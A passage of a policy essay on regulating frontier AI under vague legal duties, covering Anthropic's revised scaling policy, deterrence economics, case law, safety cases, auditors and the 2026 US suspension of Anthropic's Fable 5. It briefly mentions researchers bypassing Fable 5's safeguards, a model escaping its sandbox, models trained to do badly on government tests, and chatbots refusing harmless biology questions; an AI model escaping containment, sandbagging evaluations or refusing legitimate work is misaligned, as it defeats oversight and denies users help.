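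In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund interpret this as an implied promise to pause. They add that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was passing the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and made several changes.

| | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are inadequate | Don't train or deploy, subject to the footnote | A commitment to delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a significant lead, or if all competitors with such models have strong safeguards |
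| Safeguards for more capable future models | Anthropic's own commitments | More modest plans for Anthropic, with stricter recommendations for the whole industry |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic | A model that can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of non-binding safety goals |

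Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It later clarified that it may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate.

Anthropic (2026) says it made the revision partly because capability levels were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

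Anthropic also doubts that one company can meet the strictest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND, which describes the highest of RAND's levels of security against state-backed thieves as "currently not possible". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic calls fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and would rather ask a developer for a strong argument that the risk is low.

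Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that when staff find a required safeguard unreasonable, they put their effort into meeting its wording and neglect its purpose. He also felt that the old policy distorted risk assessment. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching it would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic faced this temptation even though it had written the rule to make itself safer, unlike Kennedy's bad man, who exploits a rule because he doesn't care about its purpose.

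On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the old threshold for AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it liked. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold two weeks later, and the timing gives reason for suspicion. However, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to cross the threshold, and the report was fairly similar to the one that crossing it would have required.

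In May 2025, the month it first applied its third safety level, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders and called the change a minor revision. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July 2026. One of them changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic said the new threshold would fit the danger better.

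The essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* criticizes Anthropic for abandoning many commitments and asks how much the company had benefited from people who relied on them. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, but they came to prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would probably have broken. They still worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

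Only some of Anthropic's reasons apply to legislation. A statute would also bind its rivals, so the objection to pausing alone would not apply. But a capability threshold set by a legislature would be just as ambiguous as one set by a company. A developer might be even more tempted not to declare that a model had crossed it, because doing so would expose the developer to legal penalties if its safeguards fell short. A statutory threshold would therefore need someone other than the developer to decide whether a model had reached it.

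### How much care a firm takes when the duty is unclear

A firm under an open duty has no number to stay below, but it still has to decide how much to spend on safety. The usual economic analysis of that decision is Craswell and Calfee's *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). They had set out the mathematics in a 1985 working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*.

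Uncertainty about the law affects a firm in two opposing ways. A careless firm might escape punishment, because the court might turn out to be lenient, and this makes care less worthwhile. But each extra precaution also lowers the chance that the court will find the firm at fault, and this makes care more worthwhile. A simple version of the model has the firm choose its spending on care, x, to make this total as small as possible:

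x + D × P(required care exceeds x)

Here D is the penalty in dollars, not the disproportion factor it stood for in earlier examples, and P is the probability that the court will demand more care than the firm took. Suppose the penalty is $10 million and the firm expects the court to require about $5 million of care. The firm's uncertainty about that requirement follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and a larger standard deviation means the firm is less sure. The table gives the firm's cheapest choice in millions of dollars, rounded.

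| Standard deviation | Spending on care | Chance of the penalty | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the firm knows the requirement) | 5.0 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 2% | 6.2 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 5% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 12% | 8.5 |
| 3 | 7.3 | 23% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 89% | 8.9 |

Under moderate uncertainty, the firm spends up to about 50% more than the court is likely to require. With a standard deviation of $0.5 million, raising spending from $5 million to $6 million cuts the chance of the penalty from 50% to about 2%, which reduces the expected penalty by $4.8 million. With a standard deviation of $4 million, the same increase cuts the chance only from 50% to 40%, and the expected penalty falls by slightly less than the $1 million spent. No other increase reduces the expected penalty by more than it costs either, so the firm spends nothing and hopes that the court will be lenient.

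A regulator therefore can't assume that a vague duty makes firms cautious. If the firm is at the bottom of the table, guidance that halves its uncertainty raises its spending from nothing to $7.4 million. Further guidance cuts that spending towards $5 million, saving money the firm was wasting. Raising the penalty has a less gradual effect. With a standard deviation of 4, increasing it from $10 million to $12 million raises the firm's spending on care from nothing to $7.4 million.

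A firm's level of care also depends on how the penalty grows with the shortfall. In the example, a firm that narrowly misses the requirement pays as much as one that did nothing, so firms have good reason to leave a margin. Calfee and Craswell compare this with a penalty equal only to the extra harm the shortfall caused. A narrow miss then costs almost nothing, and uncertainty leads firms to take too little care rather than too much. Where American AI laws set penalties by severity, they may be closer to this second case, although the publicity from any violation could hurt a developer as much as a large fixed fine.

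Calfee and Craswell also consider courts that are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient, and find that these errors don't cancel out. If a negligent firm must pay for all the harm, too little care is most likely when the ideal level of risk is close to zero. A firm at that level would have little expected harm to pay for, so it would gain little by being even safer. This is worrying for AI law, because the acceptable probability of a catastrophe is presumably very low. It is also a problem that no developer could pay for the harm from a pandemic. Kotowski and colleagues likewise note that a bank that caused a financial crisis could not compensate everyone it harmed.

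Firms that dislike risk will take more care than the table suggests and will also pay to escape the uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised corporations often accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. The table shows why, since with a standard deviation of 1 the firm expects to lose $7.1 million in total and would rather have a clear requirement to spend $7 million than an unclear one that averages $5 million. When a large AI developer asks for clear rules, legislators may therefore be able to get stricter rules in return.

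How much a firm minds uncertainty also depends on whom the regulator pursues. A 2017 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog concludes that uncertainty hurts firms when the worst offenders are the most likely to face enforcement. An AI regulator with few staff would probably focus on the worst offenders when enforcing an open duty.

### Drivers and firms that judge themselves

The model assumes that firms estimate the court's likely view without bias. Korobkin doubts this, citing experiments in which people playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same facts of a lawsuit and tended to think the facts favoured their own side. A firm with this bias will underestimate what the law requires. Suppose it expects a court to require $3.5 million of care, with a standard deviation of $0.5 million, when the true average is $5 million. It will spend about $4.5 million, believing that it has left a safe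 margin, and will face an 83% chance of the penalty.

After Congress repealed the national speed limit in 1995, Montana had no numerical limit for cars in daylight and required drivers only to keep to a speed that was reasonable and prudent. In March 1996 a police officer stopped Rudy Stanko for driving at 85 mph. Stanko testified that his car was nearly new, the road conditions were perfect and he was driving safely. The officer thought 85 was too fast for a narrow road with hills and curves, but gave no opinion about what speed would have been reasonable. The Montana Supreme Court struck the provision down in *State v Stanko* (1998) because it was too vague to tell drivers what they could be punished for. The legislature then set a daytime limit of 75 mph on interstate highways.

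An open AI duty would stand a better chance against a vagueness challenge in an American court. The US Supreme Court held in *Hoffman Estates v Flipside* (1982) that courts should test business regulations less strictly for vagueness, because companies can be expected to study the law beforehand and can often ask officials what it means. Courts are also less strict when the penalties are civil rather than criminal. But a developer can ask officials only if some official has the authority and knowledge to answer. Without one, it would have to guess what the duty requires, much as Stanko had to guess what a police officer would think of his speed.

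Korobkin also describes hindsight bias, which works against defendants. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so courts may condemn precautions that were sensible at the time. Firms that expect this will take more care, which may offset their own optimism. Nobody knows by how much, and Korobkin concedes that behavioural research does not show whether rules or standards are better in general. For AI, the balance between hindsight bias and optimism depends partly on when a regulator reviews a developer's precautions. A review before release avoids hindsight bias but does not remove the developer's optimism.

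Firms can also respond to a vague duty by collecting evidence of care instead of taking care. American law often reduces a company's liability if the company can show that it has an effective internal compliance programme. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argues that there is little evidence that such programmes reduce misconduct, and that many may be largely for show. An AI developer could likewise write a long safety case that nobody uses when making decisions. A regulator might detect this by asking which launches the safety case had delayed or changed.

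### From thousands of firms to a handful of developers

The French study could detect avoidance because it had hundreds of firms at each size. Frontier AI has too few developers for that method. If six training runs a year come near 10^26 FLOP and two of them stop just below it, that could easily be chance. The lack of statistical evidence that developers avoid compute thresholds is therefore only weak evidence that they don't. A regulator would learn more by reading their training plans.

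Even large companies that governments watch closely design products around fixed thresholds, as Japan's carmakers and Nvidia did. Outside auditors may also be less strict with large clients. The auditors in Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley's study were more likely to demand corrections from small clients than from large ones. An AI auditor with only five possible customers might find it even harder to be strict.

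Whether a developer avoids a threshold probably depends most on what the law requires above it. Suppose a developer plans a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and cutting it to stay below 10^26 would give a weaker model and lose $40 million in sales (the figures are invented). If crossing the threshold means publishing documents at a cost of $5 million, the developer will cross. If it means waiting 90 days before release, at a cost of $2 million a day, crossing costs $180 million and the developer will stay below. The present American duties are mostly cheap to meet, so there is little reason to expect much avoidance yet. A legislature that attached a long delay or a ban to the same threshold should expect much more, and would need an anti-avoidance clause or a measure that developers can't adjust as easily.

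Regulators can also correct avoidance more easily when there are few developers. An official can't investigate every French firm with 49 employees, but she could ask each frontier developer why it chose the size of its last training run. She could also propose a new threshold after the first suspicious case, if the law lets her agency change it quickly.

Under an open duty, large developers probably resemble the calculating firm in Craswell and Calfee's model more than ordinary drivers do, because they employ lawyers and economists and repeatedly make the same kinds of decision. But courts have decided so few cases that developers' uncertainty could stay large for years. That puts them nearer the bottom of the table, where a modest penalty may produce no extra care.

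A penalty also deters less when the regulator is unlikely to notice a failure. If the regulator would catch only one failure in five, a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of $2 million, so a firm would rather risk it than spend $5 million on care, even if it knew exactly what the law required. Millions of people use a public chatbot, and some will report it if its filters fail, but hardly anyone outside the company can see how it uses an unreleased model in its own research. Developers under an open duty may therefore take too much care with public products, for instance by making them refuse harmless questions about biology, and too little with models they use only internally.

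## Who decides what an open duty requires, and when

Developers should become less uncertain about what an open duty requires as case law makes the duty more like a set of rules. But courts may not decide enough frontier AI cases in time, and then someone else has to work out what the duty requires before developers release their models.

### How judgments turn into rules

Two American railway cases show how this happens and how it can go wrong. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v Goodman* (1927), a train had killed a driver at a level crossing with a poor view of the track. Drivers owed only a general duty of care, but Justice Holmes wrote for the US Supreme Court that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure no train is near must stop and get out to look. He thought judges should settle such points once and for all when the answer was clear. Seven years later, in *Pokora v Wabash Railway*, the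 same court limited his rule so heavily that little of it survived. Justice Cardozo observed that a train may arrive while the driver is returning to his truck and starting it.

The court could correct its mistake because similar accidents kept happening at level crossings. AI would produce far fewer cases. In the earlier invented example, developers make 20 major decisions a year and one in ten leads to proceedings. If three-quarters of those cases settle, a court gives judgment once every two years. If each judgment takes three years and half of the remaining guidance goes out of date each year, an eighth of it is still useful when developers first read it.

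Settlements usually come without a public explanation of the legal reasoning. A developer may pay generously to keep its internal emails out of court, and other developers then learn little about what the law requires. When a court does rule, its guidance on record-keeping will probably stay useful for longer than its guidance on a particular filter.

Damages claims normally have to wait for harm, so a first judgment about an engineered pandemic would come after people had died. Prosecutors can act sooner. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum* (1993), the English Court of Appeal upheld a conviction under section 3 of the 1974 Act over a cooling system that might have spread legionnaires' disease. The prosecution did not have to show that anyone had inhaled the bacteria. A prosecution over a model that escaped its sandbox without hurting anybody could likewise set a precedent before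 a disaster happened.

### Baker v Quantum Clothing

A government can also publish advice on what a duty requires without waiting for a court. In 1972 an official British code of practice recommended that employers keep average noise over an eight-hour day below 90 dB(A), a measure of decibels adjusted for human hearing. The code included a warning that this limit would not protect everyone. Mrs Baker lost some of her hearing working in a knitting factory where noise levels were between 85 and 90 dB(A). She sued her employer, Quantum Clothing, for negligence and for breach of the Factories Act 1961, which required it to make her workplace safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

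The trial judge rejected her claim, the Court of Appeal accepted it, and in 2011 the UK Supreme Court rejected it by three votes to two. Lords Mance, Dyson and Saville held that courts should judge safety by what a reasonable employer would have known and accepted at the time. An employer with average knowledge could rely on the code until the late 1980s, when a European directive had made clear that stricter rules were coming. Lords Kerr and Clarke dissented, arguing that a workplace that damaged people's hearing was not safe, whatever employers then believed, and that the employer had to prove it could not reasonably have done more.

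The majority did not make the code an automatic defence. Lord Dyson gave three examples of when following a code might not be enough: if lobbying had weakened it, if everyone in the industry had become resigned to the danger, or if it had fallen behind technology and science. The first and third could easily apply to an AI code that officials wrote with help from a few developers.

An official figure kept this duty at 90 decibels for nearly 18 years, although an open duty is supposed to become stricter as knowledge improves. If courts respected an AI code from 2026 for as long, it would still protect developers in 2044. A court would probably apply Lord Dyson's third exception well before then, but only if somebody sued, and the judges would have to decide what year the code became too old. In *Baker*, judges were still working out in 2011 what employers should have known in the 1970s and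 1980s. An expiry date in the code would spare judges most of that work.

The trial judge had treated two larger companies more strictly because their own specialists understood the danger below 90 decibels better than most. He dated their duty from 1985, five years earlier than that of average employers. By the same reasoning, an AI developer whose researchers had found a danger that the code overlooked could not rely on the code. This protects the public, but it also gives developers a reason not to look for such dangers.

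### Approved codes and a missing radio

The noise code was older than the 1974 Act, which gives some codes more legal force. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace regulator, can approve a code after consultation and with a minister's consent. Ignoring an approved code is not an offence in itself. But if prosecutors show that a firm did not follow a relevant part of the code, the court must find that the firm broke the law on that point unless the firm shows that it complied with the law in some other way. The HSE tells firms that they will be doing enough if they follow the code on the matters it covers, so an approved code works much like a safe harbour.

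Common practice in an industry carries less weight. In March 1928 two tugs, one named the T.J. Hooper, lost two coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter. The two tugs had no working radios, and most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that this common practice did not excuse the lack of radios, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a cheap and useful device.

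So few companies develop frontier AI that all of them might leave out the same safeguard, and under Hand's approach a court could find them all careless. But courts rarely find a whole industry careless. Hand accepted that ordinary practice is usually reasonable, and a judge who knows little about AI may hesitate to say that every leading company got it wrong.

### The developer's safety case

The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the main training of a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards and said it could wait longer if it was not satisfied. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether six weeks was too short or too long.

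A safety case would make a developer explain such a decision. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as the company's board or a regulator, decides whether the release can go ahead. All three parties assume the model is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

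In one illustration, a developer must show that the yearly chance of its model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million. The developer argues that the model lacks the abilities needed to cause such an event, and supports this with test results, expert opinion and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The case allows for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once developments exceed those allowances, the developer must write a new case.

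Safety cases spread through industries such as energy and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics had argued that firms following detailed design rules did not examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Buhl and colleagues compare the two approaches for AI.

| | Specific rules | Safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changing technology | Can lock in outdated practices | Developers choose methods that suit each model |
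| Who has to find good safeguards | The regulator, which knows less | The developer, which knows more |
| Outside scrutiny | Easier, since rules are public and fairly short | Harder, since cases may be long, technical and partly secret |
| Consistency | High | Depends on the reviewer's judgement |
| Gaming | Firms look for loopholes | Weak cases may pass review |
| Industry influence | Lobbying when the regulator writes the rule | Possible favours at each review |

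Buhl and colleagues find no single approach that suits every industry. Safety cases are more useful when rules are hard to specify, developers know much more than regulators, and the law covers a few companies that can afford them. The authors think all three conditions are likely to hold for frontier AI. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that critics say safety cases give false assurance.

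A reviewer should be cautious about a safety case that claims a risk as low as one in ten million. Suppose the case depends on five independent claims, each 95% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is about 77%. If one false claim would defeat the argument, the case cannot establish that the risk is that low. A developer would need several safeguards that work independently, so that one mistaken claim would not leave the public unprotected.

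Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could also use a safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent. Because the safety case records what the developer knew and believed before the release, it should reduce the effect of hindsight on that judgment.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also relies on developers' own judgement. Its safety chapter, published in July 2025, spells out the duty in Article 55 of the AI Act to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Providers that sign up write a safety framework, assess four main kinds of risk, including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and send the Commission a report on each model. They may go ahead with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. But each provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, largely as levels of capability, and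 explains why they are suitable.

Suppose one provider's criteria allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster and another's allow 1 in a million. Both could comply with the code if the Commission found their reasons adequate, although the first accepts 100 times as much risk. The Commission could later challenge the first provider's reasons, because the open duty in Article 55 still applies.

Codes, customs and company frameworks have different legal effects, and those effects determine how far a firm can rely on them.

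| Source of content | If the firm follows it | If the firm departs from it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official code, as in *Baker* | Often a defence, unless the code is compromised or out of date | A court may count it against the firm |
| Approved code under the 1974 Act | The HSE accepts that the firm is doing enough on the matters covered | The firm has to show that it complied in another way |
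| EU Code of Practice | Helps to show compliance, but not conclusively | The firm has to show compliance by other adequate means |
| Industry custom | Evidence of care, but no defence | Evidence of carelessness |
| Developer's own framework under California's SB 53 | Satisfies the duty to follow it, but gives no protection under other law | The state can seek a penalty |

Meta refused to sign the European code in 2025, but it still has to comply with Article 55, using the "other adequate means" route.

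### Whether companies are writing the law

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that public bodies have left companies to decide what AI laws require. Its main example is the technical standards for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act. The standards bodies missed an August 2025 deadline, and providers had to work out for themselves what the Act meant. The article predicts that the first court cases will refer to the documents those providers wrote, because there will be few other points of comparison. It partly blames a shortage of people who understand both law and AI testing.

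Under the test the article proposes, a rule works only if a regulator can use it to measure a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. California's SB 53 mostly fails this test on how much risk a developer must remove, because the state holds each developer to the framework the developer wrote. The European code does better because the Commission can reject a provider's reasons, though this depends on the Commission having staff who can recognise bad ones.

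Just Security also cites the Dutch tax authority, which used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. A published limit on false accusations might have exposed the problem earlier, but only if someone had compared the results with that limit. The missing standard was therefore probably only part of the problem.

The argument is more convincing about companies' influence than about their legal authority. Judges who follow *The T.J. Hooper* can reject the practice of a whole industry, and the court in *Baker* gave weight to the 90-decibel limit partly because it was official. A court has much less reason to defer to a document the defendant wrote for itself. As the article acknowledges, providers that write their own standards therefore risk having a judge or regulator later find those standards inadequate.

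### Verifiers and auditors

Private bodies could judge developers' precautions instead. In its early form, SB 813, a bill from California's 2025–26 session, would have let the state designate private organisations to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have had a defence against some claims for injury or property damage. The certifier would have decided, before any accident, much of what reasonable care meant. AB 1405, from the same session, is narrower in its early versions. It requires auditors to enrol with a state agency if they carry out AI audits that state law mandates, and it gives people a way to report auditors' misconduct, but it leaves the content of the safety duty to other laws.

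A certificate that protects a developer from lawsuits is valuable, so developers will look for certifiers who grant it easily. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe a field experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests how serious this problem can be. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

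A legislature could do all of this for AI, though repeating an evaluation of a frontier model costs far more than repeating an emissions reading. It is also harder to show that an AI auditor's report is false, because an auditor who calls weak safeguards "adequate" can say that it was a matter of judgement, whereas a wrong emissions figure is a plain error of fact.

At the federal level, the Trump administration has accepted a looser arrangement, a voluntary accord with six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. If the companies write those standards themselves, the audits will have the same weakness as Illinois's audits of developers'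 own frameworks.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models and, if necessary, restricting or recalling them. Its main reported step was to send safety questions to about ten companies in the autumn. It appears to have imposed no fine and ordered no recall under these powers by December, and there is no known judgment on what Article 55 requires. California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 either.

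Information requests can still help show what a duty requires. If the Commission asks every developer how it tests for cheating, developers will infer that they should have an answer. The Commission would clarify the duty much more if it published the answers it found inadequate, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. A regulator that gave reasons for 20 decisions a year would provide 40 examples in the two years that courts might need to produce one judgment.

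American officials are poorly placed to do this. *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU*, an Associated Press report carried by El Comercio, says that the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. If each specialist cost $400,000 a year, the whole budget would pay for 25 and leave nothing for computing. In the earlier invented example, a thorough assessment took ten specialists three months. At that rate, the centre could complete ten a year, half of what the industry would need.

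### How the US government held back models

The public record largely supports ARI's complaint that the administration was preventing releases on "unspecified criteria", although "preventing" overstates the evidence for one of the two main cases.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told agencies to design a voluntary review of the most capable models. The order lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified process for assessing cyber capabilities. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

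Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Amazon researchers had reportedly bypassed the safeguards on a new model, Fable 5, and made it perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

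The government never published a threshold that Fable 5 had crossed. A senior official said the company's reaction to the government's concerns had led to the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If so, the decision depended partly on how cooperative the company was, which capability tests don't measure. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's findings and saw no risk beyond those other public models already posed. He may be wrong, since officials may have had secret evidence, but nobody outside the government could check any such evidence against a published threshold.

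The second case was a request. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that on 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to roughly 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said that the model did not cross its own risk threshold and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The limited release lasted about two weeks. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The centre is an advocacy group critical of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion from a different political position.

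A White House official denied giving approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. The denial may accurately describe the government's legal powers, but a company that expects an export control if it refuses a government request will probably comply.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had still not published it in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing sources, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models, although they cannot be withdrawn once released. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, has sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's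 secret rules for AI model release*).

The classified part may therefore be better described as unpublished than as unspecified. The National Security Agency could have a precise threshold for cyber capabilities, which in Kaplow's terms would be a rule. But a developer that cannot look up the threshold has to guess, as it would under a standard, and so loses the main benefit of a rule. The public also loses the main benefit of a standard, because there is no reasoned judgment for the next company to learn from. For the vaguer terms that Axios describes, even officials may have nothing precise to apply.

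No court has tested the approach, because Anthropic negotiated an end to the controls. The terms included promises to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. The Atlantic Council article points out that this private agreement gives the next company no clear guidance. Another article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop compulsory licensing without a basis in statute. That may be right, but a company that loses sales every day its model is offline has a strong reason to settle before a judge can rule.

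The government has good reasons to keep some of the process secret. If it published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do badly on them, and criminals could learn which attacks officials fear most. But it can keep the tests secret and still publish what they measure and what counts as a pass. The Atlantic Council article similarly recommends public criteria for which capabilities trigger a review and how severe a flaw must be, even if some technical details stay classified.

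It would also require the government to issue a written finding before suspending a model and to send that finding to Congress within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless officials produced new evidence. The Fable 5 suspension lasted nineteen days, so this limit would not have shortened it. The written finding would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have appealed against it and, if officials had released a public version, other developers could have learned what the government considered too dangerous.
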